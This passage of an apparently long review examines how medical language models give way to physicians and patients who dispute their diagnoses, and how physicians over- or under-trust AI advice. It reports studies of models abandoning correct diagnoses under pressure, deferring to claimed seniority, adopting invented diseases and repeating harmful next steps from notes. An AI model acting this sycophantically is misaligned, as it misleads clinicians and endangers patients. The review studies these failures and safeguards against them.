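| Configuration | Corrigibility | Resilience | Difference, in points |
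|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 3.0% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3, standard version | 93.5% | 25.4% | 18.9 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 54.3% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3% | 93.8% | 20.1 |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 11.9% | 93.4% | 5.3 |

Lopez and colleagues describe the first three as conformist and the last two as dogmatic. A physician would learn little about whether she was right from arguing with a model at either extreme, because GPT-4o accepted almost every argument and the reasoning version of Qwen3 rejected most, good or bad.

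GPT-5 without reasoning was the best of these six at telling right arguments from wrong ones, although it still abandoned nearly half of its correct answers. With reasoning, GPT-5's resilience rose by about 40 points, but its corrigibility fell by 60. In that mode, it rejected the correct diagnosis about three-quarters of the time, even though the clinician gave five reasons for it and the diagnosis was already on the model's own list.

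Some of that resistance to correction may come from which cases are counted. Researchers can measure corrigibility only on cases the model got wrong, and resilience only on cases it got right. The cases a model still gets wrong after reasoning may be the ones where the findings point most strongly to the wrong disease. Because each model is scored on a different set of cases, the differences in the table are only a rough guide to how well each model judges an argument.

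It is also uncertain how much of the change in GPT-5 came from reasoning. The large change was between no reasoning and some. Across the settings with reasoning, corrigibility stayed between 26.3% and 27.5% and resilience between 92.7% and 94.4%. But for the setting without reasoning, the researchers used a separate chat version of GPT-5, which has a slightly earlier training data cutoff. Other differences in training could account for part of the gap.

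By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 gave way to a reasoned argument for a plausible wrong diagnosis in 33.9% of runs without extended thinking and in about 43% with either of the two largest thinking budgets. A hospital would have to test a model at the setting it intends to use, because more reasoning doesn't always make a model firmer.

### Good arguments, bad arguments and no argument

A model that judged arguments on their merits would give way less often to bad ones. Lopez and colleagues tested this with three grades of wrong diagnosis, each supported by five reasons. High-quality diagnoses were alternatives that the journal's experts had found hard to dismiss. Low-quality ones were alternatives the experts had considered but set aside, for example because a test result contradicted them. Poor-quality ones were diagnoses that only an inexperienced physician would be likely to suggest.

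Twenty of the 21 configurations gave way more often to the high-quality alternatives than to the other two grades. The exception was Llama 3.3, which accepted at least 95.7% of the alternatives in every grade. GPT-4o accepted 97.0% of the high-quality alternatives, 88.8% of the low-quality ones and 78.5% of the ones an expert would not have considered, so it still accepted too many poor alternatives to protect a patient.

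The researchers also had the clinician assert the high-quality alternative without giving reasons. The table shows how often each model then gave up a correct diagnosis.

| Configuration | With five reasons | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 45.7% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3, standard version | 74.6% | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.9% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 16,000-token thinking budget | 43.4% | 43.5% |

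GPT-5 and Qwen3 were much more likely to give way when given reasons, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much less likely to. Lopez and colleagues suggest that the Claude models may examine an argument critically but treat a bare assertion as a clinician's authoritative judgement. They say their experiment can't identify the mechanism.

Sonnet's behaviour makes more sense if an opinion can be evidence. A physician who gives no reasons may be relying on something she saw that isn't in the chart, whereas one who lists five findings from the chart has given reasons the model can check. This could justify some extra movement toward the bare opinion, but 73.9% is a lot. The clinician in the experiment never claimed to have seen anything more, and nothing in the results suggests that Sonnet asked.

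This could easily mislead a physician who switches between models. She might test GPT-5's diagnosis by stating her own without arguing for it, since GPT-5 usually keeps its answer when a user merely asserts a different one. If she did the same with Sonnet, it would usually give up a correct answer.

### The best model depends on who is usually right

Whether a hospital should prefer a compliant model or a firm one depends on how often its physicians are right when they disagree with it. Let *w* be the share of disputes in which the physician is right, and suppose the model is right in all the others. When the physician is right, the model's final answer is correct if it gives way, which happens at the rate of its corrigibility. When the model is right, its final answer is correct if it holds firm, which happens at the rate of its resilience. Therefore

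accuracy after the dispute = *w* × corrigibility + (1 − *w*) × resilience

As an illustration, the next table applies this formula to three of the configurations. Lopez and colleagues did not estimate *w*, so the results in the table are not their findings.

| Physician is right in | GPT-4o | GPT-5, no reasoning | GPT-5, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of disputes | 22% | 61% | 80% |
| 40% | 42% | 67% | 67% |
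| 60% | 61% | 74% | 53% |
| 80% | 81% | 80% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 83% | 33% |

GPT-5 with reasoning and GPT-5 without reasoning are equally accurate when 0.938 − 0.675*w* = 0.543 + 0.321*w*, which gives *w* = 0.395 / 0.996, or about 0.40. GPT-5 with reasoning is the most accurate model below that value. GPT-4o overtakes GPT-5 without reasoning at a *w* of about 0.79, calculated the same way.

GPT-4o does best at the top of the range only because it repeats what the physician said. If she is right in 90% of disputes, so is its final answer, and she gains nothing by consulting it. GPT-5 without reasoning does better than always siding with the physician or always ignoring her only while *w* is between about 0.35 and 0.80. Above 0.80, she would do better to trust her own judgement than to accept the model's final answer.

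No single value of *w* fits every consultation. Suppose a physician who has examined a patient with a common complaint is right 85% of the time, while a model working from her notes is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, she alone is right in 0.85 × 0.30 = 25.5% of cases, and the model alone in 0.70 × 0.15 = 10.5%. When only one of them is right, it is therefore the physician in 25.5 of every 36 cases, so *w* is 0.71. For a rare disease, she might be right 35% of the time and the model 60%. The same calculation gives 14% and 39%, so *w* falls to 0.26.

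GPT-5 without reasoning is the better choice at the first of these values, and GPT-5 with reasoning at the second. A physician could want a more compliant model for a common complaint and a firmer one for a rare disease, and she may not know in advance which she is seeing. If models improve and physicians don't, *w* will also fall over time, and the case for a firm model will get stronger.

The formula leaves out disputes in which the physician and the model are both wrong, which may be common in difficult cases. It also combines two rates from different cases and applies them to an untested mix of disputes. Both rates come from hard published cases and carefully written arguments, so they might be quite different when a hurried physician makes a one-line objection.

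The formula also treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they often aren't. If the model wrongly holds firm, a confident physician can overrule it and lose only some time. If it wrongly gives way, she loses a warning she needed. This is a reason to accept more firmness than the formula suggests, though a weaker one if physicians tend to accept whatever the model tells them.

Xiao and colleagues found the same trade-off when the user did offer something new, in this case valid clinical evidence against a model's wrong answer. A model trained to stand firm accepted 59.7% of these corrections, while a model trained by another method accepted 98.0%. On a combined score that also required models to keep their correct answers under pressure, the firm model scored 90.0% and the other scored 35.7%. The firm model resisted empty pressure, but it also rejected about four in ten valid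 corrections.

### Pressure from physicians

Other tests from 2026 cover kinds of pressure that Lopez and colleagues did not test. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) varied who the user claimed to be. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) attributed a wrong diagnosis to a specialist. The table lists both alongside Xiao and colleagues' MED-STRESS test and Manoranjan and colleagues' study of insistent patients.

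| Study | Questions | Source of the pressure | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 800 multiple-choice questions | A user who objects for three turns, in one version as a senior physician | Nine | Models gave up between 8% and 98% of their correct answers |
| Ping and colleagues | 500 general medical questions | A user who makes one false claim as a physician, nurse, medical student or layperson | Five | Models gave up 9.0% of correct answers to physicians and 5.1% to laypeople |
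| Geduk and colleagues | 200 dental and jaw radiology cases | A radiologist's wrong opinion, stated with the case | Five | Accuracy fell from 53.5–65.0% to 28.5–44.0% |
| Manoranjan and colleagues | 1,391 diagnostic cases | A patient who insists on a wrong diagnosis for three turns | Nine | Models adopted the patient's belief in 23.2% of conversations |

The percentages aren't comparable across rows, because the studies used different models and counted different things. Some of the gap between the first two rows is probably due to how hard the user pushed. Ping and colleagues allowed one challenge, whereas the user in MED-STRESS returned twice more and escalated each time.

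MED-STRESS shows that high initial accuracy does little to keep a model from giving way. The researchers used only questions that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had all answered correctly in a preliminary run. In the test itself, GPT-4o had the highest initial accuracy of the nine models, 97.9%, but kept only 41.5% of its correct answers to the end. Gemini 2.5 Flash began at 93.8% and kept 92.2% of its correct answers. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model tuned for medicine, kept 7.2%. Larger models did not always do better, since the smaller of two Qwen3 models kept 80.4% and the larger 58.3%.

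How often GPT-4o gave up a correct answer depended heavily on the type of pressure. It gave up 16.2% of its correct answers when the user only asked it to check again, 58.1% when the user suggested that the wrong answer was safer for the patient, and 63.1% when the user made a plausible but false physiological argument. When the user spoke as a senior physician correcting a junior one, it gave up 96.2%. This is a problem in hospitals because a consultant who is wrong may be the person who most needs a second opinion, and GPT-4o would almost always have given way to her.

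Persistence also mattered, as the smaller Qwen3 model had given up 5.9% of its correct answers after one turn of pressure and 19.6% after three. The pressure grew stronger with each turn, so the increase may not be due to repetition alone, but the user never supplied a new clinical fact. Testing this model with only one objection would have been a poor guide to how it behaves in a longer argument.

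Ping and colleagues compare physicians with other users most directly. They took questions and verified answers from a collection based on US National Institutes of Health websites and wrote a plausible false claim for each question. They varied the user's role (four options), the level of evidence (three), the point in the conversation (two) and whether the system prompt included the verified answer. They tested each combination ten times on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 1.2 million trials.

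When users challenged a model's answer, the odds that it would give way were 2.62 times as high for physicians as for laypeople, 2.19 times as high for medical students, and 1.23 times as high for nurses. Some extra deference to physicians is reasonable, but this ranking is a poor measure of expertise. Two of the models, Mistral Small and Qwen2.5, gave way more often to students than to physicians.

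These were general questions about diseases, so the physician had no patient to examine, and any deference was to her training alone. The user's role was also stated only in a phrase at the start of the message, which a model has no way to check.

Fabricated evidence made the models give way more often when it appeared in the user's first question, but less often when the user cited it to challenge an earlier answer. Some users cited an invented journal article, and others cited guidelines from an organisation that doesn't exist. The invented guidelines raised the rate of giving way from 2.0% to 3.1% in a first question and lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7% in a challenge. This may be because the models spent more of their written reasoning examining the evidence when they had already answered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was similarly more resistant when a clinician gave reasons, but GPT-5 and Qwen3 were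 less resistant.

Models in this study gave way 2.8 times as often when challenged as when the first question contained a false claim. The two rates measure different events, because a challenge counted only if the model's first answer was correct. Ping and colleagues note that an earlier study using the same collection of questions found the opposite. In their own study, results varied more between questions than between models, so the choice of questions may explain some of the conflict between studies.

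In the radiology test, Geduk and colleagues presented wrong diagnoses without arguing for them. They gave ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 the same cases in three versions, all in Turkish. One version had no hint, another said that the finding was thought to be associated with a particular wrong diagnosis, and the third attributed that diagnosis to a specialist radiologist. The odds that a model would accept the wrong diagnosis were 2.9 times as high when it was attributed to the radiologist as when it was unattributed. The models also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, but in the radiologist version they were no more confident when right than when wrong, so a physician couldn't have used those ratings to identify the answers that the false opinion had made wrong.

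The radiologist in this test was wrong every time, so deferring to her could only lower the models' accuracy. A real specialist would probably be right more often than these models, which reached at most 65.0% without help. If the specialist were right in 85% of such cases, a model that always adopted her diagnosis would be more accurate than any of the five working alone, but useless as a check on her. The drop in accuracy shows that the models can't tell when a specialist is mistaken, but it doesn't show that they defer too much.

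### Pressure from patients

Patients have evidence about how they feel and when their symptoms began. They are much less likely than a physician to know which disease fits those symptoms, so *w* should be lower when they dispute a diagnosis, and a firmer model is better.

Manoranjan and colleagues tested how much the content of a patient's belief affects whether a model gives way. The simulated patient insisted on a close alternative to the correct diagnosis, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ, or a disease that doesn't exist. Eight of the nine models resisted the belief more often as it became less plausible, as they should. But Google's Gemma 3 27B adopted the invented disease in half of its conversations.

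How patients argued also affected how often models adopted the belief. Models adopted it in 43.0% of conversations when the patient claimed to have a rare disease and a history of being dismissed by doctors. For three other kinds of patient, including one who said that another AI system agreed with them, the average was between 12.6% and 21.9%. A history of being dismissed is a reason to listen carefully, but it is little evidence for one disease over another.

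The researchers also included a patient who expressed mild doubt without suggesting any diagnosis. On average, models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of these conversations. The patient offered no alternative for them to adopt, so they were reacting to the doubt itself. Models abandoned even diagnoses they had given their highest confidence rating, at rates ranging from 26.7% for MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, to 93.5% for the smallest Llama model.

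The newest models in the study rarely accepted the patient's suggestion, but they still lost accuracy. When the patient proposed a close alternative, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each lost about 12 percentage points on questions adapted from the US medical licensing exam. The researchers had turned off the models' reasoning modes, so these figures may not hold with reasoning on.

Choosing a model for physicians based on its record with patients would be risky. A developer who trains a consumer chatbot to resist mistaken patients may also make the chatbot harder for physicians to correct. Ping and colleagues found that models respond differently to patients and physicians, but the physicians in their study were always wrong, so the study can't show whether the same models would accept a physician's valid correction.

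## What happens when physicians accept the model's answer too readily?

A model that keeps its correct answers under pressure helps a patient only if the physician takes those answers seriously. But when the model is wrong, the patient depends on the physician to object, and two well-known biases make her less likely to do so.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person encounters. Suppose the physician treating the breathless 67-year-old reads "pneumonia" on her screen before she enters the room. She may ask mostly about coughs and chills, attribute the sharp pain to an infected lung, and never look at the patient's calves. Reading the model's answer can change which evidence she collects, even though it gives her no new facts about the patient.

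Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Many electrocardiographs, which record the heart's electrical activity, have software that interprets the recording. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease consultations, cites a study of recordings that such software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the mistake led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

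Physicians can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

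One proposed explanation for that gap is that the physicians had little practice in prompting a model. If so, some of them may never have seen the answer GPT-4 could have given. The gap therefore doesn't prove that physicians rejected good advice.

### Who should go first?

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to close the gap by improving how physicians and GPT-4 work together. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's, and comment on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Seventy American physicians took part, nearly all in internal medicine and 39 still in training. Each had an hour for up to six cases from the 2024 trial. The cases described real patients and had never been published.

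The researchers assigned 27 physicians to enter the case into the model and read its five diagnoses and seven next steps before writing their own answers. The other 43 first wrote answers using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the model, read its response, and kept or revised their answers. Physicians who didn't know the source of an answer scored it out of 19 points.

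| Who answered | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 146 | 75% |
| The same physicians after a second opinion from the model | 146 | 82% |
| Physicians who read the model's opinion first | 108 | 85% |
| The model alone | 30 | 87% |

Physicians scored significantly higher with the model in either order. But no group in the trial worked without the model throughout. The rise from 75% to 82% was within the same physicians, so some of it could come from looking at the case a second time. The gap between 75% and 85% is better evidence because it is between physicians randomly assigned to different groups.

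The model's own score is less certain than the others. It is based on five answers to each of six cases, and the paper reports it as 87% in one place and 90% in another. The physicians using the model scored no higher than the model alone on either figure.

Physicians who read the model's opinion first scored 3.0 percentage points higher than those who read it second (95% confidence interval, −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which made up four of the 19 rubric points, physicians who read the model's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher, a statistically significant difference.

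It would be risky to conclude that the model should go first. GPT-4 scored higher than the physicians on these cases, so anything that kept them closer to its answer, including anchoring, would tend to raise their scores. The researchers hadn't planted any errors in its advice, and a physician who anchored on a wrong answer would do worse.

The model's analysis wasn't independent when the physician answered first, either. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 consultations for cases where all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the analysis the model presented as its own. All three appeared in 48% of consultations when the model had read the physician's answers, and in 3% when it hadn't. The order of work therefore changed the physician's and the model's exposure to each other's answers, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

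The second opinion also did some harm. The score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 cases and fell in 12, usually by one point. Fourteen of the 43 physicians never questioned the model or discussed the case with it, yet all 14 changed something in their answers after reading its response. Nearly everyone in both groups said its recommendations made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses.

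### Advice with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

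Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Their accuracy on the single most likely diagnosis was 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages include the three cases without errors. If the groups did equally well on those, the overall loss of 14 points means a loss of about 28 points on the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted GPT-4o, so the loss among those who read the errors was probably larger.

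All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. The course did not fully protect them from flawed recommendations, and the trial can't show whether it helped at all because it had no untrained physicians for comparison. The trial also had no group working without advice, so it can't show whether physicians who received flawed recommendations did worse than they would have alone.

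A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a similar design with 72 trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. All the physicians received ChatGPT recommendations with errors in three of six cases, so the trial does not measure how much the errors lowered scores. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's record on standard tests and a colour-coded accuracy rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, which suggests that prompting physicians to check recommendations more carefully can recover some of the loss.

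### Does experience protect a physician?

An experienced physician has more knowledge for spotting a wrong answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test of this by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

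| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group lost 37 points. The loss may be a different size in practice, because physicians have months to learn how reliable a product is, and its first ten answers are not deliberately made correct as they were in the study.

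*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found a similar pattern for middle ear infections. Its index of automation bias was 1.4 among medical students and 0.9 among physicians with at least 11 years' experience, where a value above 1 means that the advice pulled clinicians toward the wrong diagnosis. The experienced physicians were also less likely than the students to stick to a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right, so they seem to have judged the advice better rather than simply resisted it more.

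Specialists may have less to gain from a model. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not improve specialists' performance. Biased lists removed much of the benefit. Less experienced physicians, who gain the most from a model, are therefore often the least able to tell when it is wrong.

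### Explanations and citations

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, before language models were common in hospitals, Jabbour and colleagues tested the hope that physicians would notice a model's mistakes if they could see its reasons. They gave 457 American clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure (sudden difficulty getting enough oxygen), along with chest X-rays and predictions from an image-reading model. Without the model, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when they also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction.

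Other predictions came from deliberately biased models, one of which favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The highlighted areas should have exposed the bias, but they did little to help clinicians notice it.

A language model can give reasons that are easier to check, such as a quotation from a guideline. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches dermatology texts and cites its sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each worked through 16 questions. For each question, they gave an answer, read CORA's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer, and then gave a final answer.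 Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The next table covers the questions on which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
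| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians had good reason to pay attention to CORA's citations, because it was right far more often when its sources supported its answer. But the citations also misled them when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, and they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 such cases. An unconvincing image explanation does less damage than a citation that seems to support a wrong answer.

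The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Physicians who had already accepted CORA's answer may have judged its sources more favorably as a result, which could explain some of the apparent effect of the citations.

### Improving on poor advice

Wrong advice does not always make a decision worse. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians treating sepsis must decide how much fluid to give and what dose of drugs to use to raise blood pressure. The study's program, which is not a language model, finds similar past patients and recommends the combination of fluid and drug doses with the lowest predicted risk of death.

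In the records of 6,928 patients, the program's recommendations looked better overall than what clinicians had done. This advantage disappeared in patients who had many abnormal signs or whose treatment options varied widely. Five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment for six such complex cases, which the researchers then gave to 228 American critical care physicians.

Physicians chose one of the best treatments 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time when they saw the program's single recommendation. That difference could be due to chance, but the physicians who saw the recommendation did far better than the 31.8% they would have reached by always following it.

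The physicians showed some automation bias. They chose the exact treatment the program recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% when they worked unaided, and the increase was not clearly smaller for poor recommendations. But when the recommendation was poor, many chose a treatment one step away from it, such as slightly less fluid. These adjusted plans were much more likely to be among the best than plans further from the recommendation. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, one of them because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me".

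Sivaraman and colleagues also tried less directive advice, expecting it to let physicians judge more independently. Physicians chose one of the best treatments 47.9% of the time when they saw two or three options to consider, and 42.9% of the time when they saw only options to avoid. Offering more choice did not lead physicians to scrutinise the advice better. Several physicians who saw the options to consider found them confusing, because the program recommended opposing treatments with similar confidence.

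A physician can partly correct a treatment recommendation, for example by giving half a litre less fluid than a program recommends. She has less room to do this with a diagnosis, because there is no midpoint between pneumonia and a blood clot.

### How trainees describe their own practice

In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 physicians training to be general practitioners in Germany. Eight said they used AI every day and seven several times a week, mostly through free applications on their own devices. All the findings below are self-reported, since nobody observed the physicians at work.

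Fourteen of the 17 said they used models for ideas, such as diagnoses they hadn't considered, and 14 said the decision remained theirs. Twelve said they checked answers against guidelines or standard references. But one pointed out that recognising a mistake required already knowing enough about the subject, which is least likely when a physician most needs help.

Nine trainees described using a model to check an opinion they had already formed. One said, "I had already given it some thought beforehand and really just want it confirmed." If a physician includes her opinion in the prompt, the model may well agree with it, because models tend to adopt what clinicians tell them. Eleven trainees said that AI reduced their uncertainty, and nine warned that the reassurance could be false.

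Only three admitted that a model had strongly influenced them or nearly done so. The true number could be higher, since people often don't notice what has influenced them. Four thought younger or less experienced physicians were the ones at risk. Seven said general practitioners are more exposed than hospital physicians because they often have no colleague nearby to ask.

Clinicians' actions can also differ from what they say about trust. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment in which most participants were nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The interviews are better evidence of how trainees want to use these tools than of how well they resist them.

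### When physicians override the advice

Clinicians often do catch mistakes. In the electrocardiogram study, which involved real patients, they rejected the false label in about three-quarters of cases. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, Google's medical language model, in which general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists who reviewed its output usually spotted these hallucinations, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they all missed.

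Physicians can also make mistakes by rejecting good advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* measured how often clinicians reading photographs of the ear were right when they accepted or rejected a program's diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the program's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They accepted the program's answer in 395 of these and were right 95.9% of the time, but they were right in only 31.7% of the 104 readings where they rejected it.

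Professors and senior residents were right more often than junior residents when they overruled the program. Professors were right in 11 of 26 cases, senior residents in 14 of 30, and junior residents in 8 of 48. The clinicians did show some judgement about what to reject, since at most 68% of the answers they rejected were correct. But many of their overrides replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one or preserved a mistake.

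In 219 answers in the CORA study, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. The physicians ended with the right answer in 141 of these, or 64%. If they had always adopted CORA's answer, they would have been right in 171, or 78%. They rejected good advice 61 times and gave up a correct answer for bad advice 17 times, so in this study excessive caution led to more wrong answers than excessive trust.

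That result depends on how good the model is. The sepsis physicians would have done much worse if they had always followed the advice. CORA's physicians also had no patient in front of them whose appearance might have justified overriding the model.

A hospital can't judge how carefully its physicians check the model's answers by counting overrides. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, and two physicians each override ten of its answers. The first overrides the ten wrong answers and corrects them all, so she ends with 100 right answers. The second overrides ten at random, nine of them right and one wrong. Even if she corrects the wrong one, she ends with 82 right answers, fewer than the 90 she would have had by accepting everything.

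### Does the right to override amount to examining the default?

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that relying on physicians to reject bad recommendations assumes they will review them effectively and consistently, which people don't always do. Hospitals and developers often present this power to reject recommendations as the main protection against bad ones. The experiments support AHRQ's warning, but they also show physicians catching details the model made up and correcting poor treatment plans.

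In those successes, the physicians could compare the advice with something they knew, such as what a heart scan showed or how much fluid a patient could tolerate. They have much less to check a value judgement against when it is built into a default. When the model recommends a CT scan for the breathless woman, every medical fact in its answer may be correct. To examine the recommendation, her physician would have to ask whether she shares the priorities behind it.

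Being able to cancel the scan doesn't lead the physician to ask that question or help her answer it. If she accepts the recommendation, the record will look the same whether or not she considered the woman's preferences. Most of these experiments would not have detected the omission either, because they scored answers against a correct diagnosis or an expert rubric. A physician who adopted the model's priorities along with its correct diagnosis could have received full marks.

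Physicians still need the right to override the model's defaults, because examining a default doesn't help the patient if the physician can't change it. But a physician will override a default only when she has a reason to disagree. On a question of values, that reason often has to come from the patient, and the woman who wants to sleep at home can give it only if someone asks her what she wants.

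## Which safeguards keep steering useful and limit its harm?

A physician can check only the answer she receives, which her own note may already have distorted. A hospital can try to prevent this distortion before she sees the answer, most simply by adding a sentence or two to her note.

### Admitting doubt

Lopez and colleagues tried this on the misleading notes that had led models to drop correct diagnoses. In one version, they began the note with a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning and might have made errors. In another, they left the note unchanged and described the user in the system prompt as an inexperienced clinician "highly prone to making mistakes". A third version combined the two changes. They tested GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3 Flash at its low reasoning setting.

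The misleading notes had lowered the rate of listing the correct diagnosis by 10.4 percentage points for GPT-5, 3.2 for Sonnet and 2.9 for Gemini. All three versions reversed these losses. With the statement of doubt, Sonnet listed the correct diagnosis in 73.0% of runs, slightly more than the 70.5% it reached with no note. The models also kept the large gains they made from expert notes, so they were still using what the clinician wrote.

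The statement combined an admission of doubt with a request for an unbiased, independent analysis, so the experiment can't show which part helped. But the system prompt about an inexperienced clinician worked about as well without such a request, so doubt about the clinician probably has some effect of its own.

The paper's supplement gives an example of a misleading note with the added statement, but the example contains the correct diagnosis and the right tests. This is probably a copying mistake, because when a note did contain the diagnosis, Sonnet listed it in about 90% of runs, not 73%.

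The additions did less to improve the ranking of diagnoses. Sonnet ranked the correct diagnosis first in 35.9% of runs with the original misleading notes and in 40.3% to 43.0% with the additions. GPT-5 and Gemini improved little or not at all. For the breathless 67-year-old, a blood clot might return to the list but stay below pneumonia.

The next table shows how often the models repeated the harmful next steps in the misleading notes. All figures are averages across the three models, and those in the "after" columns are also averaged across the three versions.

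| Potential harm | In at least one of 20 runs, before | After | In more than half the runs, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 53.1% | 20.7% | 23.2% | 2.8% |
| Moderate | 53.5% | 19.0% | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Severe | 31.1% | 23.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| Death | 29.6% | 23.5% | 3.7% | 2.9% |

Mild and moderate steps became much rarer, but the potentially fatal ones did not. The models also differed greatly, which the averages don't show. After the additions, Sonnet repeated no more than 18% of the steps in any category. GPT-5 repeated 11 of the 27 potentially fatal steps at least once before the additions and between 10 and 14 afterwards, depending on the version. A rise from 11 to 14 could be chance, but there is no sign that the additions protected GPT-5's users from the most dangerous suggestions.

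Lopez and colleagues propose that software should ask clinicians to flag their uncertainty and pass this on to the model. That would miss physicians who are confident but wrong, who most need the protection. A hospital could instead add a statement of uncertainty to every note automatically, since expert notes still helped when it was included. These results come from notes, though, and a model told to doubt the physician might also be less likely to accept her later corrections.

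Phrasing a suspected diagnosis as a question may also help. *SWAY* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models were much more sycophantic after statements than after questions, and more so when the user wrote in the first person. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a similar finding, that sycophancy rises as users move from questions to statements to convictions. A physician who asks "Could this be pneumonia?" should therefore sway a model less than one who writes "I think this is pneumonia", though researchers would need to check this on clinical notes.

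### Asking twenty times

A model may repeat a harmful step in one run and leave it out of another. A majority rule can filter out such steps. Software sends the same prompt many times and keeps only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers.

Suppose the breathless woman's physician writes that she suspects pneumonia and plans to give antibiotics and send the patient home. The software runs the model 20 times with her note. These counts are invented:

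| Next step | Answers containing it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CT scan for a clot | 17 | Kept |
| Antibiotics | 12 | Kept |
| Examine the calves for swelling | 8 | Removed |
| Send her home tonight | 6 | Removed |

The majority rule removes the dangerous suggestion to discharge the patient, which a physician who asked once would have had a 30% chance of seeing. It also removes a useful examination and keeps the unnecessary antibiotics. Such a rule filters out suggestions that the model makes only occasionally, but it keeps a mistake that the physician's note causes most of the time.

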